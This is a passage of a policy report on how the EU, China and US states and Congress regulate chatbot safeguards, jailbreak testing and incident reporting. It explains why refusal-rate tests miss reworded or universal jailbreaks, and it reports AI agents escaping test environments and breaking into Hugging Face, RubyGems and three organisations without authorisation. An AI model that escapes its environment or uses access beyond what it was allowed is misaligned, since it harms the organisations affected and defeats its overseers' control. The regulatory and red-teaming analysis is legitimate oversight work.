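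| Florida State University shooting, April 2025 | Florida sues OpenAI, June 2026 | About 13 months, without a binding rule |
| Death of Sewell Setzer, February 2024 | SB 243 takes effect, January 2026 | About 22 months |
| Death of Adam Raine, April 2025 | Liability still in dispute, December 2026 | Nearly 20 months so far |

Both new laws came from bills that were already in progress, and a legislature starting without one would probably take longer. The European Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, before the Grok images appeared, so legislators could add the ban to it. California's legislators had introduced SB 243 in January 2025, before Adam Raine's death, and his case added to the pressure for it.

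Eleven months is quick for a law, but a developer could release five or six models in that time if it kept the pace of OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra about two months apart. The delay matters less if the law concerns a result, such as a generated nude image of a real person, because it then applies to every later model. A verdict on GPT-4o would come long after its users had moved on. It could still affect newer products if the jury objected to a feature they share with GPT-4o, such as remembering personal secrets or encouraging users to keep talking.

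## Testing duties in the European Union and China

The European Union and China both require developers to test a chatbot's safeguards before anyone has come to harm. An EU developer must attack its own model, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and send its reasoning to the regulator, but the rules set no standard for how hard a jailbreak must be to find. A Chinese developer must show that its chatbot refuses at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and answers nearly all of a set of permitted ones. These tests use single questions, which a real attacker would reword.

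### The models that Article 55 covers

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a systemic risk must come specifically from the abilities of the most capable models. It must also significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

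The law presumes that a model carries such a risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. That many calculations would take about 23 days on 5,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ a second. The threshold covers the models behind the leading chatbots but leaves out most small ones. Other parts of the Act, such as the ban on nudification tools, can still apply to products built on small models.

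Developers of the covered models must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", or red-teaming. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Article 55 sets no minimum hours of red-teaming and no maximum success rate for attacks. The duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them.

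### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) in July 2025 to explain how developers can meet these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. The chapter's drafting groups had independent chairs, whose names appear first on the code.

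Signing is voluntary, but *Article 55* requires a developer that does not sign to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Signing does not prove compliance, but it gives the company and the regulator an agreed list to work through.

The signatories include Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to a copy of the Commission's list on the website AI for Less Suffering. Anthropic has also signed. xAI (now SpaceXAI) signed only the safety chapter, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. No major Chinese developer was on the first list, although the Act applies to any company that offers a covered model in the EU.

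### What the Code requires on jailbreaks

The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaking as an example. Developers must test this before release, with at least the skill they would expect of a real attacker. They must consider how far people have already got round the safeguards and how likely the safeguards are to weaken. When they judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, they must leave a margin for safeguards that fail.

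The Code lists four risks that every developer must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and large-scale manipulation. Developers must also consider other risks, such as harm to public mental health and sexual images made without consent, but they decide whether these count as systemic. A company could therefore follow the Code closely on nerve agents but do much less to stop a chatbot from encouraging a teenager's suicidal thoughts.

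Both the developer's staff and independent outsiders must test the model. Samwald and colleagues allow two exceptions. A developer can skip outside testing if the new model is no more capable and no riskier than one it has already assessed. It can also proceed without outside testers if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty.

To give testers enough time, the Code suggests at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most evaluations. This would improve on earlier practice. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that one developer had never given an outside evaluator more than three weeks of continuous access before a release. That developer did let some evaluators test with its safety filters off, which helps them learn whether the model has a dangerous ability that a safeguard conceals.

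After release, developers must give selected outside evaluators free access to their most capable public model, to its private reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not punish evaluators for publishing, but they can delay publication by up to 30 business days, or longer if the findings would increase the danger. These terms are much better than those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks, which forbid disclosure without the company's consent. However, the protection apparently covers only evaluators the developer has selected, so a researcher who finds a jailbreak by accident might not benefit.

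The Code also forbids developers from training their models on the evaluators' prompts and answers without permission, so that the same attacks remain usable in later tests.

### Updates and incident reports

A developer must finish a full risk assessment before it puts a new model on the market. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, normally receives the report by the day of release. If the developer later changes the model in a way that affects its abilities or risks, it must finish a new assessment before users get the changed version. The workload therefore grows with the pace of releases, and a company that releases a more capable model every two months must send the AI Office six full reports a year.

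Developers must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless a more capable model will replace them within a month. For companies that release models often, this deadline matters much less than the duty to report on each new release.

If a jailbreak discovered after release undermines the developer's reasons for calling the risk acceptable, the Code requires the developer to revise its report within "a reasonable amount of time". It sets no deadline for repairing the safeguard. Under this wording, the 19 days that Anthropic's Fable 5 was off the market and a three-month repair could both be reasonable, depending on the danger.

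The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are much more precise, with the first report due within a set number of days after the developer learns that its model was involved.

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
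| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must report a suspected link as well as a proven one, if the suspected link is reasonably likely to exist. In the final report, the developer must explain the model's output, the inputs that led to it and how any safeguard failed, so a jailbreak that caused harm should appear there.

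A jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause harm is at most a "near miss", for which there is no such deadline. Amazon's discovery about Fable 5 would probably not have triggered one of these reports, even though the US government thought it serious enough to withdraw the model. The developer is also the first to judge whether its model caused a harm. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, and a company that takes this view may conclude it has nothing to report.

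### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, lists the Commission's four main powers: to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrective measures and impose fines. Corrective measures can include restricting a model or taking it off the EU market. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million.

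The Commission used the first of these powers on 24 August. It sent developers what it called a "simple request for information", with extra questions for those covered by Article 55, the lawyer Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a scientific adviser to support model testing.

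Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission had asked developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice and how they monitor use after release. The last three questions are directly relevant to jailbreaks. A developer that ignores such a request can receive a second one, and can be fined for ignoring that.

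A second round of information requests followed two incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had asked both companies for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews, said the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient.

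In both cases the models were still in testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to them. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. The Commission replies that its rules cover a model from the start of its main training run until its retirement. This dispute matters less for jailbreaks, because the public can jailbreak only models it can use.

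The enforcement reported so far consists of questions rather than orders or fines. This is a reasonable start, since the Commission needs evidence before it can penalise anyone, but it does not yet show whether the AI Office can tell a strong safeguard from a weak one. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If teams of six spent four weeks on each model, the unit could complete at most 78 evaluations a year, and fewer after allowing for holidays, legal work and reading reports.

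### What a process duty leaves undefined

Under the Code, each developer sets its own standard for acceptable risk. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) to help companies draft their own policies. It allows a model that could help novices make biological or chemical weapons to go on sale only if thousands of hours of red-teaming have failed to produce a universal jailbreak. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe this requirement and that developers can choose another.

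Suppose company A requires its model to withstand 1,000 hours of expert attack, and company B requires five hours. Outside experts then find a universal jailbreak in each model after seven hours. Under the companies' own rules, A must hold its model back and improve the safeguards, while B can release its model. A loses sales because its policy is more demanding, even though the two models are equally easy to break.

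The AI Office could tell company B that five hours is not "sufficiently robust". But the Code sets no minimum, so the Office would have to show from the evidence that five hours is too short for that model and that danger. B could answer that its classifiers and account bans make up for a weaker model. The dispute might last longer than the two months before B's next release.

The Code's open wording also has an advantage. Developers must test their safeguards with methods that are at least state of the art, so the standard should rise as methods improve. A fixed minimum could quickly become too low. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed 10 minutes to break one leading model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. If legislators had set a minimum of one hour when the first model came out, the second would have lasted more than seven times as long as required,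 and its developer would have had no legal reason to improve further. But the Code's standard will rise only if someone decides what the state of the art is, and at present the developers make the first proposal.

Dependence on developers' own reports is a more serious weakness. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report about an incident in May 2026, when its models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing code. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

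The Commission replies that it has "everything in place" to enforce the rules. This claim has some basis, because developers must give the AI Office full, uncensored reports, including random samples of what their models wrote in tests, and the office can ask for more samples or run its own tests. The public sees much less, because developers need to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk.

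Benifei agrees that the powers are adequate but wants the AI Office to have more staff, money and political support. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can answer an order by saying it has fixed the problem or moved to a different model. This would be especially troublesome with jailbreaks, because a new model may have the same weakness as the old one. The AI Office could check for that weakness by running the old attacks, with variations, on each replacement.

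### Filing before release in China

China regulates public chatbots mainly through the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad.

A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this rule covers general-purpose chatbots. The provider sends its local CAC office a report on its own tests, along with the test questions, its list of blocked keywords and the rules it gave the people who labelled its training data. Officials review the file and may test the chatbot themselves before the national office decides.

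The filing system works much like licensing, because providers wait for the decision before they launch. By the end of March 2025, the CAC had accepted 346 services. Companies that build a product on a model already on file usually go through a simpler registration.

A developer in the EU must give the AI Office its report by the day of release, but it does not need permission to release the product. In China, where permission is required, the regulator can stop a weak product before anyone uses it, but the approval process also delays good ones.

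### The refusal test

The detailed requirements first appeared in February 2024 in TC260-003, a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. It is officially a recommendation, but providers have little choice but to follow it because officials use it to judge filings. It kept the three main tests of a chatbot's answers, which the 2024 document set out as follows.

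| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers acceptable? | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Does it refuse what it should? | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer what it should? | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Western auditors could usefully copy the third test, because a chatbot that refused everything would fail it. But the permitted questions cover subjects such as Chinese history, culture, ethnic groups and the political system, so the test mainly stops chatbots from avoiding sensitive topics altogether and does not show whether they would help a vaccine researcher.

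Providers write their own question banks. A provider that knows the questions can train its chatbot to refuse them, or add their keywords to its filter, without making the chatbot much safer. Officials can reduce this problem by asking questions of their own.

Even without cheating, a test score has a margin of error. A chatbot that would refuse 93% of all the questions in a very large bank should fail, but if tested on a random sample of 300, it would pass by chance about one time in ten.

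### Why a high refusal rate can mislead

Suppose two chatbots each refuse 291 of the 300 forbidden questions, so both score 97% and pass. A tester then asks the same questions disguised with a jailbreak circulating online. The first chatbot refuses 280 and the second refuses 15. The original test did not detect this difference because it used only plain wording.

An attacker can also keep trying. At the 95% pass mark, someone who rephrased a request independently each time would have an even chance of getting an answer within 14 attempts. If one of those wordings were a universal jailbreak, the attacker could use it on every other question in the bank, and the official score would still be 97%.

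The 2024 document did require providers to suspend users who entered illegal content, or obviously tried to obtain it, three times in a row or five times in a day. If the filter recognised every attempt, a user with a 5% chance of success each time would have about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in the three attempts that led to a suspension. But a good jailbreak looks harmless to the filter, so it might never count towards the limit.

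A fixed question bank is still useful for catching mistakes. It takes little time to run, so a developer can repeat it after every update to see if the safeguards have weakened. Chinese providers must already repeat their own assessment after an important update. A regulator could make the test far more informative by keeping part of the bank secret and adding versions of each question disguised with jailbreaks found since the last round.

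### How Chinese models resist jailbreaks

Tests in 2025 found large gaps in the safeguards of Chinese models, despite the filing system. In January, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automated attack on DeepSeek's R1 model with 50 harmful requests, and all 50 succeeded. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American model, was also poorly protected, and the same attack succeeded against it 96% of the time. The rate for OpenAI's o1-preview was much lower, at 26%.

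CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, published a larger evaluation in September 2025. With a common jailbreak, a later version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The Commerce Department promotes American AI abroad, so it had an interest in this result, but small choices in the test would not explain such a large gap.

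CAISI ran copies of the model on its own computers, without the filters DeepSeek uses in its public service. According to DeepSeek's own figures, published in *Nature* the same month, about a quarter of R1's answers to risky questions were unsafe without the filters, and a jailbreak raised this to more than four-fifths. The share stayed below a tenth in both cases when the filters were on. China's filing test applies to the service with its filters, so R1 could pass in China while the downloadable version, which anyone can run without filters, remained easy to jailbreak.

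The public service has weaknesses too. In a test published in March 2026, CCDH and CNN posed as violent teenagers without using a jailbreak, and DeepSeek's chatbot helped them in at least half of its responses. But they posed as users in the United States and Ireland, and China's measures protect only the public in mainland China, so the test does not show how the chatbot treats teenagers there.

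These figures concern particular models, most of which are now more than a year old. Newer Chinese models may resist jailbreaks better. Outsiders can learn little about this from the filing system, because the CAC publishes the names of accepted services but not their test results.

### Political rules and safety in one score

The Chinese documents list 31 kinds of risk in five groups. The first group, violations of "core socialist values", includes subversion of state power and damage to the country's image alongside terrorism, violence and pornography, and the second covers discrimination. The bank of forbidden questions must include at least 20 questions on each of the 17 risks in these two groups. None of the 17 deals specifically with chemical weapons or hacking, where Western developers have concentrated their strongest safeguards.

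Critics object that this makes political censorship part of the definition of a safe chatbot. A single combined score also does not show which rules the chatbot follows. If 20 questions in a bank of 500 were about terrorism, a chatbot that answered all 20 and refused the rest would score 96% and pass, despite failing completely on one of the most dangerous subjects. Publishing a separate score for each kind of risk would reveal this failure and let outsiders distinguish protection against violence from protection of the Communist Party.

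Every regulator builds values into its rules. The EU's Code includes risks to democracy and fundamental rights among those developers should consider, and China's list includes many harms that Europeans would also want a chatbot to avoid. This is a fair defence of China's rules on discrimination or terrorism, but it does not justify counting a refusal to criticise the government as evidence of safety.

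Chinese authorities have also begun to address the more extreme dangers separately. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance, covers the misuse of AI for weapons and cyberattacks and the loss of human control. The framework offers guidance but sets no pass marks. If the standards committee turned it into tests, the committee would have to decide, like the AI Office in Brussels, how much jailbreaking effort a safeguard must withstand before a chatbot is safe enough to release.

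## State laws, voluntary federal testing and bills in the United States

American law mostly lets developers decide whether a chatbot's safeguards are good enough for release. California and New York require large developers to publish safety plans and follow them. The federal government tests new models by agreement with the companies, although in June 2026 it used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 off the market. By December, members of Congress had drafted three bills that would give officials formal power to block a release.

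### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, two weeks before he signed the companion-chatbot law, SB 243. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In 2024 Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which included a "kill switch" requirement to be able to shut a model down completely.

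The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework that explains how it identifies dangerous abilities, reduces the danger, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any important change to the framework.

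With every new model, a large developer must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessment and state how far outsiders took part. A company that used no outside testers can comply by saying so. In July 2025 legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators, but they removed it from the final text, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

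The law's main strength is that a company must follow its own framework. If a developer promises to hold back any model that experts can jailbreak in under 100 hours, then releases one that took them seven hours, the state's attorney general can sue. But it is much harder to show that a developer has broken a promise of "appropriate safeguards", so the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

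Industry groups criticised the same gap before the bill passed. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association called the bill "untethered to measurable standards", as quoted in Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). He also called it overly prescriptive. Both complaints can be fair, because a bill can require a company to write many documents without specifying how safe its product has to be.

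The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% in the EU. Penalties for several violations would add up, but a large developer could still find paying them cheaper than delaying a release by a week. It might worry more about the damage to its reputation.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now very similar. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments cut the maximum penalty for a developer's first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for each later one from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

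The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), copies most of California's definitions word for word. It differs mainly in deadlines and supervision.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened |
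| Report if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's new office can also write rules, while SB 53 gives California's emergency office no comparable general power. Large developers must register with the New York office and pay its running costs. In both states the public will see only anonymised summaries of the incident reports, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York.

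Illinois went further on testing. CSIS reports that its law, SB 315, makes outside evaluation compulsory, which California and New York do not.

### Would the companies have had to report Fable 5 or the GAO results?

Both state laws define four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to a model's parameters that leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The third is loss of control of a model, resulting in death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

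The Fable 5 jailbreak fits none of these categories. Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard, but nobody was hurt or stole the model. The model did not deceive Anthropic, and any deception came from the users, who presented a security review as ordinary programming. Anthropic therefore had no duty to report the jailbreak to California, even though federal officials thought it serious enough to withdraw the model.

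The results of GAO's covert test were not reportable either, since investigators obtained the attack plans and harmed no one. The more surprising point is that the laws might not have required a report even if someone had carried out one of the plans. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also arise in one of three ways:

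- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model itself carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

GAO's first scenario was a homemade bomb, which is not among the weapons the laws list. Its second was an attack on the electrical grid by a person following a plan, so the model would not have acted alone. The laws also exclude information that is available elsewhere in much the same form, and GAO acknowledged that the information in the plans was not new. Whether that exclusion applies is open to argument, because a tailored plan may differ from its scattered sources. A company would not need to rely on it, though, because the first two points already put the scenarios outside the laws.

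The cyberattack rule leaves a similar gap for jailbreaks. If a criminal jailbroke a model and directed it step by step to break into a bank, the rule would not apply, because the criminal would be overseeing the model. Legislators evidently wrote the rule for runaway models. The EU's Code, by contrast, requires a developer to report a death within ten days if its model directly or indirectly led to it, whatever weapon was used.

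Most reports under the state laws will therefore come after people have been hurt, which is too late to judge whether safeguards are keeping pace. Legislators could fix this by adding a fifth kind of reportable incident, the failure of a safeguard that the developer's risk assessment depends on. This would cover a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, but not minor failures such as a user getting Claude to swear. New York's office may be able to make this rule itself, because the law lets it consider further reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency.

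State officials can also get information by subpoena. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* describes how they responded after OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform. In August 2026, fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records, citing consumer protection and privacy laws, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent one on 30 September and said he was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law. A subpoena can obtain evidence about a jailbreak that no incident report would contain, but only after an official learns that something went wrong.

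### Voluntary testing before release

President Trump's administration at first opposed rules of this kind. In December 2025 Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override them. The administration's position changed after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April because of the model's ability to find software flaws. CSIS quotes Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, as saying that future models might have to go through a process and be released "after they've been proven safe".

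The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker than that. It called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it stated that it created no licensing requirement.

Thirty days is enough to find most of the jailbreaks described so far, but it leaves little time to fix them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) broke Fable 5's safeguards within days, while Anthropic took 18 days to announce a fix for Amazon's jailbreak. If testers found a serious jailbreak on day three and the fix took 18 days, they would have nine days left to test the fixed version. If they found a second jailbreak in that time, the company would have to delay the release or launch with a known weakness.

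The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the government's testing. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the administration renamed it. Officials may change the full name again, because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but people in Washington were still calling it CAISI in December. CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI) to test models before release, as well as earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

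These agreements let CAISI examine a model and its safeguards, but do not let it stop a release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law to impose the controls on Fable 5 in June.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

In the weeks after the order, the government became more involved in releases than the word "voluntary" suggests. It forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 on 12 June, then asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October 2026, concludes that this is in practice a licensing system.

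A developer can still release a model without asking permission, so there is no licensing in the strict sense. But a company that had watched Anthropic lose its best product for 19 days would think hard before refusing a request from the same officials, even if they made no threat.

OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree to the request, however. AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, and a careful developer might have started with a limited release anyway. One forced withdrawal and one accepted request are also little evidence of a system. The description fits better if officials routinely expect developers to wait for their consent, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

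The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on the testing framework, so outsiders cannot check it. Some secrecy is justified because a developer that knew the test prompts could train its model to refuse them, and a published jailbreak would help attackers. Neither reason applies to the basic rules, such as which models the framework covers, whether officials test safeguards or only dangerous abilities, and what result would lead them to object.

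An open licensing system would be more demanding in law but could be fairer to developers, because it would normally have published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. Developers have none of these under the present arrangement, and the public does not know whether officials who let a model through found its safeguards strong or hardly looked at them.

### The September accord and its deadlines

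On 29 September, leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that the accord's commitments are voluntary and that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. The accord therefore also applies to today's chatbots.

On 3 December, Reuters reported the first deadlines, saying that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, set the deadline for hiring auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

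Four weeks is very little time to choose an auditor. The auditors must also be in place a month before the standards are, so they will start work without knowing what the companies have to achieve. They could prepare in January by learning how each developer tests and repairs its safeguards. But a company might choose an auditor that suits its present practices and then press for standards that match them.

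"Internal controls" is also a broad term. It could mean requiring senior approval for a release, or requiring a company to find and fix universal jailbreaks before launch. Only the second has much to do with how well safeguards work. A developer could pass an audit that checked only whether a safety team exists and meets, even if an expert could jailbreak the developer's chatbot in ten minutes.

A coalition of advocacy groups had already told the Senate that voluntary promises were not enough. In a letter of 16 September published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, ARI (2026), the groups asked for binding standards set by the government and compulsory, independent audits, arguing that companies' voluntary openness reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". The signers included FAR.AI, which tests developers' models and would presumably gain work from compulsory audits.

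### Three bills and one decision

Three bills before Congress would give that decision a legal basis. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff, also a Democrat, has proposed the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who would judge a model's safeguards and what would happen in the meantime.

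| Bill | Who tests the model | Who decides on release | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer, unless the government blocks the model | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, which must approve each advanced model | Requirements for a licence |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The developer, if the model meets the standards and the Commerce Secretary does not block it | Safety standards set by the government |

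Suppose testers find a universal jailbreak for biological weapons after seven hours, and the developer considers that level of resistance good enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could release the model unless officials showed it was dangerous, and officials would have no federal standard to cite. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would have to persuade officials to approve the model before releasing it. Under the SAFE AI Act, release would depend on whether the government's standard required more than seven hours of resistance.

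The two Acts also differ in who is harmed by a slow decision. If officials take two months under the FRONTIER Act, the public spends that time using a product whose safeguards may be weak. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer loses two months of sales, so it has a strong reason to supply good evidence early.

Government evaluators inside the companies could see much more than outsiders with a few weeks of access. They could watch a company fix a jailbreak, then attack the new version the same day. But working so closely with staff who have spent months preparing a launch might make them reluctant to find fault with it. If developers instead choose and pay independent organisations, a strict evaluator may not be hired again.

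The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that directly addresses the speed of development. It would let CAISI require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' abilities grow. In principle, officials could use this power to hold a developer back until its safeguards caught up.

Most of the bill would take effect 18 months after it became law. Hashim and colleagues, who consider it the strongest of the three, call this delay its biggest problem. A company that releases a model every two months would release nine in that time. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, so officials could stop a release long before they had standards for judging it, much as they did in June. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that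 this power would be limited to "serious and immediate danger". Legislators could shorten the gap by adopting temporary standards based on what CAISI already tests.

None of the bills would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. In June, an earlier draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version of the FRONTIER Act that Obernolte introduced in July would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's revision.

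### Anthropic's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for compulsory testing in June. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares advanced models to aircraft, which cannot carry passengers until they pass technical tests. Under his proposal, approved outsiders would test each model for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism in those decisions.

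The draft bill that Anthropic later showed to members of Congress sets a higher threshold for blocking a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Evaluators who found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft reflected policies the company had promoted since June.

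The word "imminent" matters because a jailbreak seldom creates an imminent risk by itself. Someone still has to find it, want to use it and carry out an attack. The evidence about Fable 5 would almost certainly not have met this standard, and Anthropic may have intended that after its experience in June. But a universal jailbreak for biological weapons might not meet it either if no one knew of a person planning to use it. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. If officials can block a model only when an attack is close, they cannot use the power to make developers strengthen their safeguards beforehand.

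### The case against mandatory approval

The most practical objection is delay. Suppose five developers each submit a new model every two months, or 30 a year in total, and each review takes a month. A regulator with enough staff for two reviews at a time could finish only 24 a year. After a year, six models would be waiting, and a newly submitted one would wait three months for its review to start.

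Delaying a new model can make the public less safe when it has better safeguards than the old one. For example, GPT-6 Astra refused dangerous biology requests more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a three-month wait for approval would have left users with Sol for another three months. A sensible law would let developers strengthen safeguards without waiting, and require approval only when a model's abilities grow. The regulator would also need enough staff to meet a fixed deadline.

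Another objection is that officials may choose poor tests. Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information to regulate complicated products well, and that laws written too early can miss the real dangers. He supported transparency laws in 2025 for this reason, but now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that transparency is still the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

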